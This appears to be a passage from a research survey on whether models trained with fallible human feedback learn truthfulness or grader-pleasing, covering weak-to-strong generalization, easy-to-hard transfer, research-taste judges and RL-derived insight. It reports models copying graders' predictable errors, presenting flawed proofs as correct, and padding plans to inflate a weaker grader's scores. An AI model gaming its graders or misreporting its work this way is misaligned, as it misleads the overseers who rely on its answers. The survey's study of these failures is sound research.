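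As Cotra argued, when a model can predict graders' errors, it earns more reward by pleasing the graders than by being right. Random errors favour neither approach, because the model can't predict them from the questions.

Once the training data is free of predictable errors, a model earns the same reward for answering truthfully as for pleasing graders, so the outcome depends on which rule it learns more easily. Optimists expect it to be the truthful one, because a capable model already understands the subject well and training only has to bring out that knowledge. Pessimists point out that a model trained on a vast amount of human writing is also good at predicting what people will say.

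### Students that outperform their supervisors

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI by putting a small model in the place of the fallible human. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels. They then calculated how much of the gap the flawed labels had closed:

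gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Here "student" is the large model's accuracy when trained on flawed labels, and "ceiling" is its accuracy when trained on correct ones. In an image-recognition version, the supervisor's accuracy was 56.6 per cent, the student accuracy was 64.2 per cent and the ceiling was 74.9 per cent. The large model therefore recovered 42 per cent of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling, whereas a model that only copied the supervisor would have recovered none of it.

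The main experiments used language models of very different sizes, up to GPT-4.

| Task | Gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | more than 20%, often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | near 0% with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% with supervisors closer to the student's size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | about 10%, almost never above 20% |

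The last task, the one a reward model performs in RLHF, had the worst result. Its "correct" labels were human preferences, so even full recovery would only have shown that the student could predict approval.

On the language questions, the researchers got much better results by also rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when those contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical recovery from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent. On some question sets it helped little or did harm, for example when the two models were close in size.

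The students did copy some mistakes. Burns and colleagues often found that students agreed with their supervisors much more often than the supervisors were right. If, for example, a supervisor is right on 60 questions in 100 and the student agrees with it on 75, they must share a mistake on at least 15. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it learned the supervisor's errors. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have helped, but finding the peak requires correct labels.

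Larger students copied fewer of the errors than smaller ones did, which supports the optimists. But these students had no particular experience predicting small language models, whereas future models will have a lot of experience predicting people. The researchers warn that this difference may make their results look too good.

### Errors that are easy to predict

An appendix to the same paper comes closer to testing the two rules. In one experiment on science questions, the researchers gave the supervisor only some of the information available to the student, so that the student could reproduce the supervisor's mistakes exactly. The student hardly improved on its supervisor. When the researchers replaced the supervisor's labels with equally inaccurate labels with random errors, the student became substantially more accurate than its labels. The difference therefore came from how predictable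 the mistakes were.

To make the supervisor's opinion obvious, they then added a sentence to each question in which somebody said "I think this is correct" or "I think this is incorrect", matching the supervisor's label, and asked what the model thought. Average recovery fell from about 20 per cent to 0.2 per cent. Even with the extra reward for confidence, it fell from about 80 per cent to about 5 per cent.

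When the grader's opinion was easy to read, students learned to repeat it, although they could have done much better. This is an extreme case, because the label was written in the question. But real users often state their opinion when they ask something, and a model that can predict its graders' opinions well may not need to see them stated. The training data also included the supervisor's errors, so the experiment doesn't show what a model learns when graders are right throughout training and wrong only later.

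Later work mostly agrees that predictable errors are the main obstacle. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proposes that a student copies, roughly, the mistakes that involve features it represents well and the supervisor doesn't. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's accuracy and concludes that the supervisor must be good and that long training does harm. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports that a gap remains between students with weak supervisors and models trained on correct labels, and it treats choosing which labels to trust as the central problem.

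However, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, found that just filtering out wrong labels can lower the quality of the remaining questions, so the student generalises poorly to hard ones. They improved both the labels and the questions, and on two mathematics benchmarks some of their models recovered the whole gap.

Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* that plain training often leaves the student worse than its supervisors on questions unlike those it trained on. They got better results by combining several supervisors and learning how much weight to give each. This failure matters for human feedback because the tasks people can't check will probably differ from those they can in many ways besides difficulty.

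### From easy problems to hard ones

Developers could avoid most grading errors by training only on problems that people can mark reliably. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested whether this works. They gave Llama 2 either easy or hard examples, then tested it on hard questions in science, mathematics and general knowledge. Their measure was:

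gap recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

Giving a model hard examples instead of none raised its accuracy on hard questions, and easy examples usually produced between 70 and 100 per cent of that gain. On college-level science and mathematics, third-grade science questions, written for children of about eight, produced 57 per cent of the gain, compared with 74 per cent for eighth-grade questions. When the researchers assumed that people mislabel hard questions twice as often as easy ones, easy examples became the better choice once about 10 per cent of them were mislabelled.

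Recovery can be high even when the gain is small. If a model scores 50 per cent with no examples, 54 with hard ones and 53 with easy ones, the recovery is 75 per cent, though neither set of examples helped much. In some of the tests, as few as ten examples were enough, and ten school questions are too few to teach a model college physics. Hase and colleagues think the examples bring out knowledge the model already has. They also couldn't rule out that it had seen some of the test questions during its original training.

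Results were less encouraging in chess, where Burns and colleagues trained models on correctly labelled easy puzzles. The models improved on average but did no better on the hardest puzzles than before training.

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) also tested whether the grader's skill would carry over. They trained a process reward model on competition problems of levels 1 to 3, then used it to reward a small model's attempts at problems of all five levels. The small model had reference answers only for the easy problems. The researchers repeated the experiment with a second set of worked solutions.

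| Training | Accuracy, levels 1–3 | Accuracy, levels 4–5 |
|---|---|---|
| First set: imitating easy solutions | 28.2% | 12.2% |
| Then reinforcement learning on all levels | 45.4% | 14.9% |
| Second set: imitating easy solutions | 44.1% | 14.9% |
| Then reinforcement learning on all levels | 53.8% | 16.0% |

The test had about 260 hard problems, so the gains amount to roughly seven problems in the first case and three in the second. Training with iterated direct preference optimisation instead lowered accuracy on hard problems from 14.9 to 10.7 per cent when it included problems of all levels. Graders trained on easy problems were more useful for choosing among many finished solutions, where they helped most on hard problems. Skill at judging solutions seems to have carried over better than skill at writing them.

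Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, dispute the optimistic reading. They estimated how hard questions are for AI systems from the published results of thousands of language models, using a formula from educational testing:

P(right answer) = sigmoid(ability − difficulty)

In one study, researchers sorted six datasets into ten levels of difficulty, trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Training carried over best to neighbouring levels. The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, and sometimes the model did worse than it had without the training.

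The two studies measure difficulty differently. Hase and colleagues mostly defined it by human standards such as school grade, while Kordi and colleagues found that most such standards have little relation to what is hard for models. The earlier study fits the question about human feedback better, because people's ability to provide reliable labels depends on what people find hard. But the later one shows that a task only slightly harder for people can be much harder for a model, and a developer may not know whether a new task is one of these.

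### Ability without honest reporting

Most of these experiments test a model's ability to get the right answer. They provide little evidence about whether it would report a right answer that its graders would reject. On a college physics question, an expert grader would approve the official answer, so a model that had learned to please experts would score as well as one that had learned to answer correctly.

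One result suggests that a model's answers can fall short of what it has learned. Burns and colleagues used correct labels to train a simple classifier to read answers from a model's internal activity. The classifier was right 72 per cent of the time on the original model, and 78 per cent of the time after the model had trained on a weak supervisor's flawed labels. The second figure was noticeably higher than the accuracy of the trained model's own answers. Training on flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to find inside the model, even though the model still gave some of the wrong ones. But the classifier needed correct labels, and its success doesn't prove that the model was knowingly giving wrong answers.

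Verifiable rewards come from an automatic check, such as a program that marks mathematics. If the program marks correctly, it never rewards a model for agreeing with a mistaken grader. But a model that learned to be right would earn the same rewards as one that learned to produce whatever the checker accepts. Learning to satisfy the checker doesn't determine how to answer a question that has no checker. On those questions, the model's answers may depend on other parts of its training, including human approval.

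Bad habits may carry over too. In the olympiad experiment by Petrov and colleagues, models almost always presented their poor proofs as correct. Training that gives no reward for "I don't know" encourages this habit, and a model may keep it on tasks where nobody can check the answer. Later models write better proofs, but this may not be due to transfer, because developers now also train models directly on proofs.

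If Leike's guess about why Anthropic has made slow progress on fuzzy tasks is correct, it also counts against the idea that reasoning transfers easily. Neither case isolates the effect of verifiable rewards on factual accuracy or the admission of uncertainty. That would require testing the same model on open questions before and after training with those rewards, with nothing else changed.

### Separating the two rules

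A more decisive experiment would use questions whose correct answers are known to the researchers but hidden from the graders. The researchers would train the model on graders' feedback, using only questions the graders mark correctly, and then test it on questions where most graders favour the same wrong answer. Each question would need several wrong options, because a model that can't work out the answer should spread its mistakes among them, while a model that pleases graders should choose the one they favour.

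With invented numbers, the results on 100 such questions might look like this:

| Model | Right answer | Graders' wrong answer | Other wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, trained on gold labels for similar questions | 80 | 5 | 15 |
| Learned to be right | 75 | 7 | 18 |
| Learned to please graders | 20 | 70 | 10 |
| Ability did not carry over | 35 | 16 | 49 |

The control shows that the model can answer the questions. Without it, researchers couldn't tell a dishonest answer from an honest failure. A model might also have learned the graders' misconception from its original training text, rather than adapting its answers to them. To check, the researchers could tell the model that its answers will be graded by a group with a different known misconception. If its mistakes change to match the new group's misconception, the model is adapting its answers to the grader.

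Parts of this experiment have been done. The appendix by Burns and colleagues used hidden correct labels and known errors, but its graders were small models or artificial rules, and the errors were present during training. Wen's team used human graders and correct labels, but tested the model on the same kinds of task it had trained on. None of the experiments described so far combines human graders, correct feedback in training and a test on questions that the graders get wrong. Burns and colleagues suggest having third-grade children supervise the strongest models as a simple way to include people.

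### Automating the checkable research first

Carlsmith builds a plan for alignment research around this kind of experiment. He distinguishes judging a piece of research from judging the process that produced it. He says judging the process largely means finding out how an AI generalises from work people can evaluate well to work they can't.

He divides research into three kinds. In the easiest kind to evaluate, success means improving a number, such as a benchmark score. Normal science is harder to evaluate because people must decide whether an experiment was worthwhile and what its results mean, but further experiments and formal methods, such as mathematical proof, can expose mistakes. Conceptual research, which includes philosophy, forecasting the distant future and much work on overall safety strategy, lacks both checks. People can only think and argue about it, and their disagreements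 often last.

Carlsmith proposes first automating the research that experiments or formal methods can check, then using the results to help people decide whether to trust AIs' conceptual work. AIs as good as the best human researchers could run huge numbers of experiments on debate and other forms of assisted judgement. They could also study how training generalises, look for ways to detect scheming, and work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

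The most serious objection to the plan is that even after researchers test an oversight method on questions with known answers, someone still has to judge whether it will work on questions without them, and that judgement is itself conceptual. Carlsmith accepts that these experiments are harder to run in fields like philosophy, where people have no answer key and don't agree on which work is good.

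Carlsmith answers that people wouldn't have to rely on reading the AI's arguments, because they could also examine its behaviour and internal workings. He notes that even Yudkowsky, who doubts that people can evaluate AI-written alignment research, makes an exception for interpretability because people can verify its results. Carlsmith is also cautiously optimistic that building the first safe AI researcher at the level of top human experts won't require major conceptual advances. He concedes that it will require some conceptual judgement, because people must combine many kinds of evidence into one assessment of the risk, which is the step that worries Bowkis and colleagues.

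This answer makes the final step smaller, and there is some evidence that smaller steps help. In Kordi's experiments, training carried over best between neighbouring levels of difficulty. Burns and colleagues had each model supervise a slightly larger one, instead of having the smallest supervise the largest directly. This clearly helped in chess, but only a little on language questions and not at all in predicting human preferences. In all these experiments, the researchers could use correct labels to check whether each step had worked, which they couldn't do for most conceptual research.

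## Can a model learn research judgement from human feedback?

A model that answers questions well may still be poor at choosing which questions to ask. There is no answer key for research judgement when the choice is made, because nobody knows the results yet.

Feedback on the choice of research project is slow. A project may take months, and other researchers may need years to find out whether it was useful. The feedback is also incomplete, because people see results only from projects that somebody carried out. A laboratory that pursues one idea out of ten rarely learns whether another would have done better.

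Expert opinion is quicker but scarce. For *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra et al., 2025), 25 experts compared research plans for 100 machine learning goals. Three experts judged each pair of plans and had 45 minutes per judgement, or 225 hours in total. At that rate, one person working full-time would need about 12 years to make a single judgement on each of the 33,000 prompts that OpenAI used for InstructGPT's comparisons.

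Experts also disagree, sometimes without either being wrong. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two researchers who made opposite choices between the same research proposals. If one cares more about novelty and the other about broad usefulness, both may have chosen sensibly. A majority vote would then hide a difference in values instead of correcting an error.

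### Learning from citations

Citations are a kind of feedback that science already produces in bulk. Researchers who cite a paper show that they found it worth mentioning, usually after some time to read it and perhaps build on it. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations to train a model to judge papers. From 2.1 million papers released up to 2024, they made 720,341 pairs matched by field and date, and labelled the paper with significantly more citations as the better one. The model read both papers' titles and abstracts, reasoned about them and picked one. It earned 1 point if its choice matched the label and 0 if not.

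The researchers then tested it on other papers and other measures of success. These are the results for a model with 30 billion weights:

| What the judge had to predict | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Reviewers' scores at the ICLR conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |

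The judge saw each pair of papers twice, in opposite orders, and got credit only if it was right both times. Guessing at random would score 25 per cent, and always choosing the first paper would score zero. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to choose the same paper in either order. This probably explains much of the gain for the smallest model, whose score rose from 5.3 to 61.9 per cent.

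Some of the skill carried over between fields. When Tong and colleagues trained the larger judge only on computer science, its accuracy rose by 3.4 points in mathematics and 6.5 in physics. Training on all fields had raised it by 9.8 and 16.8 points, so more than a third of the gain in each subject came from patterns it shares with computer science.

These tests include few close calls, because the researchers chose pairs with a clear gap in citations. A research group choosing between its two best ideas faces a harder problem. The 2025 papers also had little time to collect citations, so that test measures early success. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some papers receive few citations at first and become influential much later.

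### What citations measure

Researchers cite papers that are correct and important, but also papers that supply a convenient tool, belong to a crowded field or make a claim they want to dispute. Matching by field and date removes some of these influences. Tong and colleagues ran two further tests, one comparing papers linked to the same computer scientist and the other comparing papers on closely similar topics. Training still improved accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 points, so the judge had learned more than which laboratories and topics are popular.

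But the judge couldn't check whether either paper was right, because it saw only titles, abstracts and dates. In one example, it correctly chose a paper on an optimisation algorithm over one on generating training data, partly because algorithms stay in use while data pipelines change quickly. This is a sensible way to forecast demand, but it would apply equally if the algorithm paper's results were wrong.

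The agreement with ICLR reviewers is better evidence that the judge recognises quality, because reviewers are supposed to read the whole paper. But the judge predicted online attention about as well, which suggests it also learned what attracts readers. And citations can't correct a mistake that a whole field shares, such as the 19th-century belief in the aether.

### Writing ideas for the judge

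Tong and colleagues next used a small version of the judge as the reward for a model that proposes research. For each highly cited paper from 2025, the model read the title and abstract and wrote titles and abstracts for several follow-up studies. The judge compared every pair, and each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won. With four ideas, one that beat two of the other three would earn 0.67. Because the reward only measures how ideas compare with each other, an idea can score well even when all of them are poor.

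Three other language models compared the generator's ideas from before and after training. By majority vote, they preferred the trained generator's idea for 81.5 per cent of the test papers and 83 per cent of papers from later in the year. None of the three had supplied the reward, so the generator could not have learned their individual quirks directly. But language models tend to share errors, and in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, training against three AI judges also raised the share of wrong answers that a fourth judge accepted.

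In the same study, the researchers trained a second generator with a judge that had not learned from citations. Its ideas still beat the untrained generator's 73 per cent of the time, and 70.5 per cent of the time on the later papers. Most of the advantage therefore appeared without the citation data, perhaps because any language-model judge rewards features that other language models rate highly.

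The generator's task also differs from the judge's training. An abstract of a published paper describes work that somebody did, so its claims had to hold up at least in that attempt. A generated abstract can claim a general method and a large improvement without anyone having tried the method. A judge that has seen only finished work has had no chance to learn which of these claims would fail. Tong and colleagues did not carry out any of the ideas, and they say the evaluation may not fully reflect the ideas' potential.

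### Plans that experts preferred

Human experts did judge the models that Goel's team trained, though the task was narrower. People chose the research goal, and the model planned how to reach it. The researchers used a language model to extract goals from published papers, along with a rubric for each. One goal was to improve the instructions AI systems are given for using software tools. Its rubric required, among other things, that the plan be fully automated and include a rule for when to stop making changes. A frozen copy of the original model graded each plan, and the reward was the share of rubric items the plan satisfied.

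Experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70 per cent of judgements. On a ten-point scale, the average score rose from 7.3 to 7.9. They also compared the plans on particular qualities:

| Quality | Share preferring the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| Meets the stated requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely to produce better results | 73.4% |
| Sound experimental design | 72.5% |
| Clear to execute | 43.7% |
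| Feasible, without needless complexity | 36.4% |

The trained model wrote more thorough plans that were harder to carry out. Its grader was partly responsible, because it gave rising marks for efficiency while a stronger model's marks for efficiency fell. After about 120 steps of training, the two graders' overall scores also began to diverge. Goel and colleagues used the version from step 100. Later versions added superfluous details that may have inflated the weaker grader's scores. Goel and colleagues didn't run any of the planned experiments, so the experts were only predicting that the results would be better.

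Rubrics taken from papers can also be too easy to satisfy. If the goal says that a method must be automated and the rubric gives credit for automation, a plan can score by repeating the goal. Goel's team reduced this risk by making the grader check each part for vagueness and overlooked flaws. *PaperGym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead draws the question from a paper's goal and background, and the grading criteria from its methods and experiments. It reports that 3.7 per cent of its criteria leaked into the question, compared with 11.9 to 34.1 per cent in existing datasets. A model must do more than paraphrase the question to meet such criteria, but the published method still serves as a guide to what a good plan contains.

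### One researcher's taste

A model could also try to learn what a particular researcher would choose. Fan and colleagues split this into two problems, scoring each proposal and learning how much a researcher cares about each score. They scored proposals on novelty, generality, importance, depth, parsimony (doing more with less) and algorithmic complexity. In simplified form, the preference for proposal A over proposal B is:

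U = w₁ · (difference in score 1) + … + w₆ · (difference in score 6) + adjustments for special cases

U is the sum of the differences between A's and B's scores, each multiplied by the weight w that the researcher gives that quality. The researcher chooses A if U is above zero. Suppose A scores 2 points higher than B on novelty, 3 points lower on generality, and the same on everything else. A researcher who weights novelty at 0.8 and generality at 0.2 gets U = 1.6 − 0.6 = 1 and chooses A. A researcher who weights them at 0.3 and 0.7 gets U = 0.6 − 2.1 = −1.5 and chooses B.

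Few researchers will make hundreds of comparisons, so the system starts from weights that represent a typical judgement. To improve these weights, a "teacher" model was given information from after a proposal, such as the results and later literature. It used this during training to correct the rules that a "student" model applied to the original proposal. For instance, if the student had accepted an unsupported claim of novelty, the teacher could change the rules to require stronger evidence for such claims. The student had no later information when judging new proposals. Language models also wrote the reference judgements for this stage, so human researchers didn't confirm what the system learned from hindsight.

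Seven researchers in quantum algorithms then made 15 comparisons each to personalise the system and 10 more to test it. On a scale where 1 is perfect and confident choices count for more, the personalised system scored 0.693, while several other ways of personalising a model scored between 0.42 and 0.64. But the system scored 0.680 before it had learned anything about the individual researchers, so most of its success came from predicting what researchers in general would prefer. The gain of 0.013 is equivalent to roughly one extra correct prediction in the 70 test comparisons.

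The researchers also let 20 people from several fields explore proposals, and compared the personalised ranking with that of a model that simply read each person's history. When the two rankings disagreed, people engaged more with the personalised choice in 68 per cent of the cases that weren't tied. Engagement could range from opening a proposal to adopting it. Like a thumbs-up, it shows interest but not whether the project would succeed.

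In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) went from predicting a researcher's choices to writing ideas for that researcher. Two PhD researchers and three language models each rated 2,000 ideas written in response to 400 real requests. The team trained a separate reward model on each set of ratings, then used it to train a small idea generator. Before each idea was scored, a program rewrote it in neutral language so that hype wouldn't raise its score. Another model deducted points for faults such as misrepresenting earlier work or proposing a study that couldn't be done.

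The two PhD researchers compared ideas from their own generator with ideas from GPT-4.1, without knowing which was which. One preferred the tailored idea in 19 of 30 pairs and the other in 17 of 30. Random choices would produce a combined total at least this high about 8 per cent of the time, so the result is suggestive at best. GPT-4.1 was also an old model by 2026, although still a strong baseline for a generator with only 8 billion weights.

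It is also unclear how much of the preference was personal. The reward model trained on the first researcher's ratings correctly predicted 76.6 per cent of that researcher's preferences, while the one trained on the second researcher's ratings predicted 74.7 per cent of them. For the second researcher's preferences, the figures were 80.0 per cent for the model trained on that researcher's own ratings and 74.6 per cent for the other. The two researchers evidently agreed about most ideas. Reward models trained on the language models' ratings were considerably worse at predicting both researchers' preferences, though they also received different information.

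Gu and colleagues tested whether the generators were tailored by having each of the three language models choose between ideas written for it and ideas written for one of the others. Each preferred the ideas written for it. The PhD researchers didn't take this test. The language model that judged the system's components preferred the full system to a version without the fault-finding model in 69 of 76 cases, and to a version without the personal reward in 51. By this measure, checking for general quality mattered more than matching personal taste.

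### Matching what researchers did next

Later research can provide a reference that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the model's proposal. He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues (*GIANTS*, 2026) gave a model summaries of two papers and asked it to predict the main insight of a later paper that built on both. The reward was a language model's rating, from 1 to 10, of how closely the prediction resembled the real insight. They trained the model on 10,335 examples about language processing and tested it on later papers from eight fields.

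Before training, the small model averaged 4.75, meaning it usually found the right topic but missed the main contribution. Gemini 3 Pro did about as well, and the trained model scored about 35 per cent higher than Gemini. Two computer science students compared 30 pairs of predictions and also found the trained model's closer to the real insight. Tong's citation judge ranked the trained model's insights above the original model's in 68 per cent of pairs. This is a more independent check than Tong's own generator received, because He-Yueya's team hadn't trained the model to score well with that judge.

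In the reverse test, a smaller version of Tong's generator scored well below the *GIANTS* model at predicting the insights, even when it received both earlier papers. Learning to propose ideas that seem likely to attract citations hadn't taught it to anticipate what researchers would find. The low score doesn't mean its ideas are bad, since it was trained on a different task. The *GIANTS* task leaves out much of research judgement, because He-Yueya and colleagues supply the two papers to combine, and choosing them may be the hardest part.

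Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, removed that help and tested populations of AI agents. The agents could search the literature of four areas of computing up to the end of 2025, and each wrote a research proposal. Across six language models and several sets of instructions, they produced more than 90,000 proposals. The researchers compared the citations and ideas in these proposals with those in papers that people released in the same areas in 2026.

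The human level was how closely the 2026 papers matched one another. The agents reached about 26 per cent of that level on citations and 18 per cent on ideas. The human level was itself low, with the papers scoring between 10.5 and 13.9 out of 100 for matching one another's ideas. The comparison also favours people, who could respond to discoveries made during 2026.

The agents came closest to human papers in the problems they chose, and rarely proposed the same solutions. For example, some language models use only a few of their many components, called experts, for each token, and fetching those experts from slower memory takes time. A 2026 paper describes training such a model to reuse experts it had used recently. One agent proposed the same approach. Another proposed predicting which experts the model would need and fetching them early. That counts as a mismatch on the solution, although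 it might work too.

Leike suggested that models without good research judgement could make up for it by trying many ideas. For two of the models, Zhong and colleagues increased each population from 300 proposals to the number of human papers, which was between 3.8 and 17 times larger. The match rose slowly and levelled off well below the human level. This suggests that generating more proposals won't by itself cover the ideas people would have had. It doesn't refute Leike, though, because he wanted models to filter ideas by their results.

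### Is resemblance the right standard?

A good idea can differ from everything people did in 2026. To find out whether the unmatched proposals were overlooked opportunities, Zhong and colleagues had 11 experienced reviewers score 96 proposals and 96 papers on a scale of 0 to 100, without telling them which were which.

| Documents | Overall rating | Presentation | Expected success |
|---|---|---|---|
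| 2026 papers | 49.5 | 62.5 | 70.7 |
| AI proposals with a human match | 39.2 | 58.7 | 54.2 |
| AI proposals without one | 37.9 | 57.6 | 46.6 |
| Proposals by Llama 4 Scout | 22.5 | 30.2 | 35.9 |
| Proposals by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 46.9 | 75.0 | 61.7 |

The researchers conclude that the unmatched proposals were weaker, not merely different. Reviewers expected them to succeed less often, but rated them only about one point lower overall than the matched proposals. The comparison between models is also evidence against using resemblance to human ideas as a measure of quality. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas and received the lowest ratings, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched few and its overall ratings were close to those of the human papers. These ratings are rough because the review included only about 16 proposals from each model.

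The 2026 human papers had another advantage because people seldom publish ideas that failed early, whereas the agents' proposals hadn't been filtered this way. A fairer comparison would use the proposals that researchers wrote before starting work, including those they later abandoned.

Resemblance is still a useful test of whether a model understands a field well enough to come up with ideas that experts consider worth the effort. It is limited as a training target, because a model that matched the community perfectly would propose what people were going to do anyway. This could save them time, but the model would repeat their fashions and shared mistakes, and training would penalise it for a good idea that nobody else had.

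### Testing whether a model chooses well

The citation experiments give good evidence that a model can learn to predict a research community's verdict. The evidence that it can learn to satisfy a particular researcher's preferences is weaker, and none of these experiments shows that it can choose projects that turn out better. Testing that would require someone to carry out the projects, including some that the model advises against.

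Researchers could have a model rank a large set of proposals, then pick projects at random from the top and bottom halves and run them all. Random selection matters because a laboratory that ran only the top-ranked projects would never discover which good ones the model had ranked too low. If 50 per cent of the projects from the top half succeeded and 30 per cent from the bottom half did, the researchers would need about 90 projects in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold. This might be practical for small machine-learning experiments that agents can run in a day, but hardly for clinical trials.

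People would also have to decide what counts as success. They could measure the speed of a new algorithm, but they would again depend on expert opinion to judge a new theory of how AI systems form goals.

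## Do systems trained this way produce insight of their own?

A model with poor judgement about projects might still occasionally have a good idea. In 2026, AI companies claimed that their models had made discoveries in mathematics and biology. To make such claims easier to test, we can say that a system has an independent insight if its result is new and correct, and if no person supplied the idea or picked the result out of many attempts.

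Some claims that an AI system has produced an insight fail because the idea isn't new. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that "open" there means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had published and Bloom had missed, which was useful but not original.

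The condition about selection is needed because even a program that typed at random would eventually write a correct proof. If a mathematician found that proof in a million pages of nonsense, the insight would be the mathematician's, whereas a proof checker would select it without any human judgement.

People usually choose the question, but the result can still count as the system's own insight, just as a student can have an insight into a problem that a supervisor chose. However, the wording of a question can give away part of the answer. Asking "Is there a counterexample among networks with 12 points?" gives away much more than asking "Is this conjecture true?"

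Even a clear case of insight wouldn't show that human feedback produced it, because today's systems also learn from AI judgements and machine checks.

### New abilities or more frequent ones

The exact solution to the RLHF objective implies that reinforcement learning only re-weights outputs the starting model could already produce. If so, the trained model's best ideas were already available from the starting model, but less often.

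Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They studied models trained with verifiable rewards, so their results concern machine checks, not human approval. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

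Suppose a test has two problems, and training makes a model much better at the first but unable to solve the second:

| | Success per attempt, problem 1 | Success per attempt, problem 2 | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 2% | 6% | 42% | 93% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% | 50% |

The trained model does far better with one attempt and slightly better with ten. With a hundred attempts, the untrained model does much better, because it nearly always solves the first problem and usually solves the second.

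Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Training also made the model's answers less varied. As training continued, accuracy on a single attempt rose while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

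A model that makes many attempts at a numerical problem may get the right answer by luck. The researchers therefore read the base model's reasoning on the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, which it got right in less than 5 per cent of attempts. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one attempt contained a valid argument.

They did find that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's outputs, can extend the range of problems the weaker model solves, but the new ideas then come from the stronger model.

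Others replied that the training had been too short. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. The trained model succeeded on some tasks where the starting model had failed on every attempt. The gains were largest on tasks where the starting model was weakest. On some mathematics benchmarks, the trained model did no better than the starting model when both had many attempts.

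*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that the answer to Yue's question is yes when training presents problems in a planned order. The order may matter because a model trained with DeepSeek's procedure learns nothing from a problem on which all 16 attempts fail. If practice on easier problems raises the success rate on a hard one from almost zero to a few per cent, the model can start to learn from the hard one.

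The two sides may disagree more in wording than in substance. Consider an argument with 40 steps, each of which a model gets right half the time. The model would complete the argument about once in a trillion attempts. If training raised its accuracy on each step to 95 per cent, it would succeed about 13 per cent of the time. The complete argument would almost certainly never have appeared without training, even though training introduced no new kind of step.

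A rare correct answer is also useful only if developers can identify it. With a machine check, they can run the base model a thousand times and keep the one correct answer. Without that check, graders would have to find it among 999 wrong answers, some of them plausible.

Yue's experiments used fairly small public models. Companies seldom release the base versions of their strongest systems, so outsiders can't repeat the test on the models behind the 2026 claims.

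### Ideas before and after someone tries them

The experiments on research judgement stopped at the proposal stage. Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto at Stanford University went further in two studies. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), they recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing. Of these, 49 wrote ideas and 79 reviewed ideas without knowing whether a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written them.

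Reviewers rated the AI's ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. They rated the AI's ideas slightly less feasible, though that difference could have been due to chance. But only about 200 of every 4,000 ideas the model generated on a topic were distinct.

In another version, one of the researchers chose which of the AI's ideas went to the reviewers. Those ideas received an overall rating of 5.34, compared with 4.85 for the ideas the system chose itself, so some of the quality in that version came from a person's selection.

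In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same team had 43 experts carry out ideas assigned to them at random. Each expert spent more than 100 hours on the work and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from. Ratings for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality fell significantly more for the AI's ideas than for the human ones. The AI's earlier lead disappeared, and on many measures the human ideas scored higher.

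This is quite a direct test of whether ideas are sound or only plausible, because reviewers rate the same idea before and after it is tried in an experiment. Ratings of human ideas can fall too, since most ideas look better as proposals than they do once tried. Suppose, hypothetically, that ratings fall by half a point for human ideas and 1.5 points for AI ideas. The extra point measures how much more the AI's proposals had benefited from sounding good, and a grader who saw only the proposals would have rewarded it.

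The final ratings are people's opinions of short papers, and an expert may have carried out someone else's idea badly. But the random assignment makes it unlikely that the AI's ideas went to worse researchers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training included human and AI feedback, but Si's team did not train it on reviewers' ratings of ideas, so the gap did not come from training it to please those reviewers.

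### The same model with and without a score

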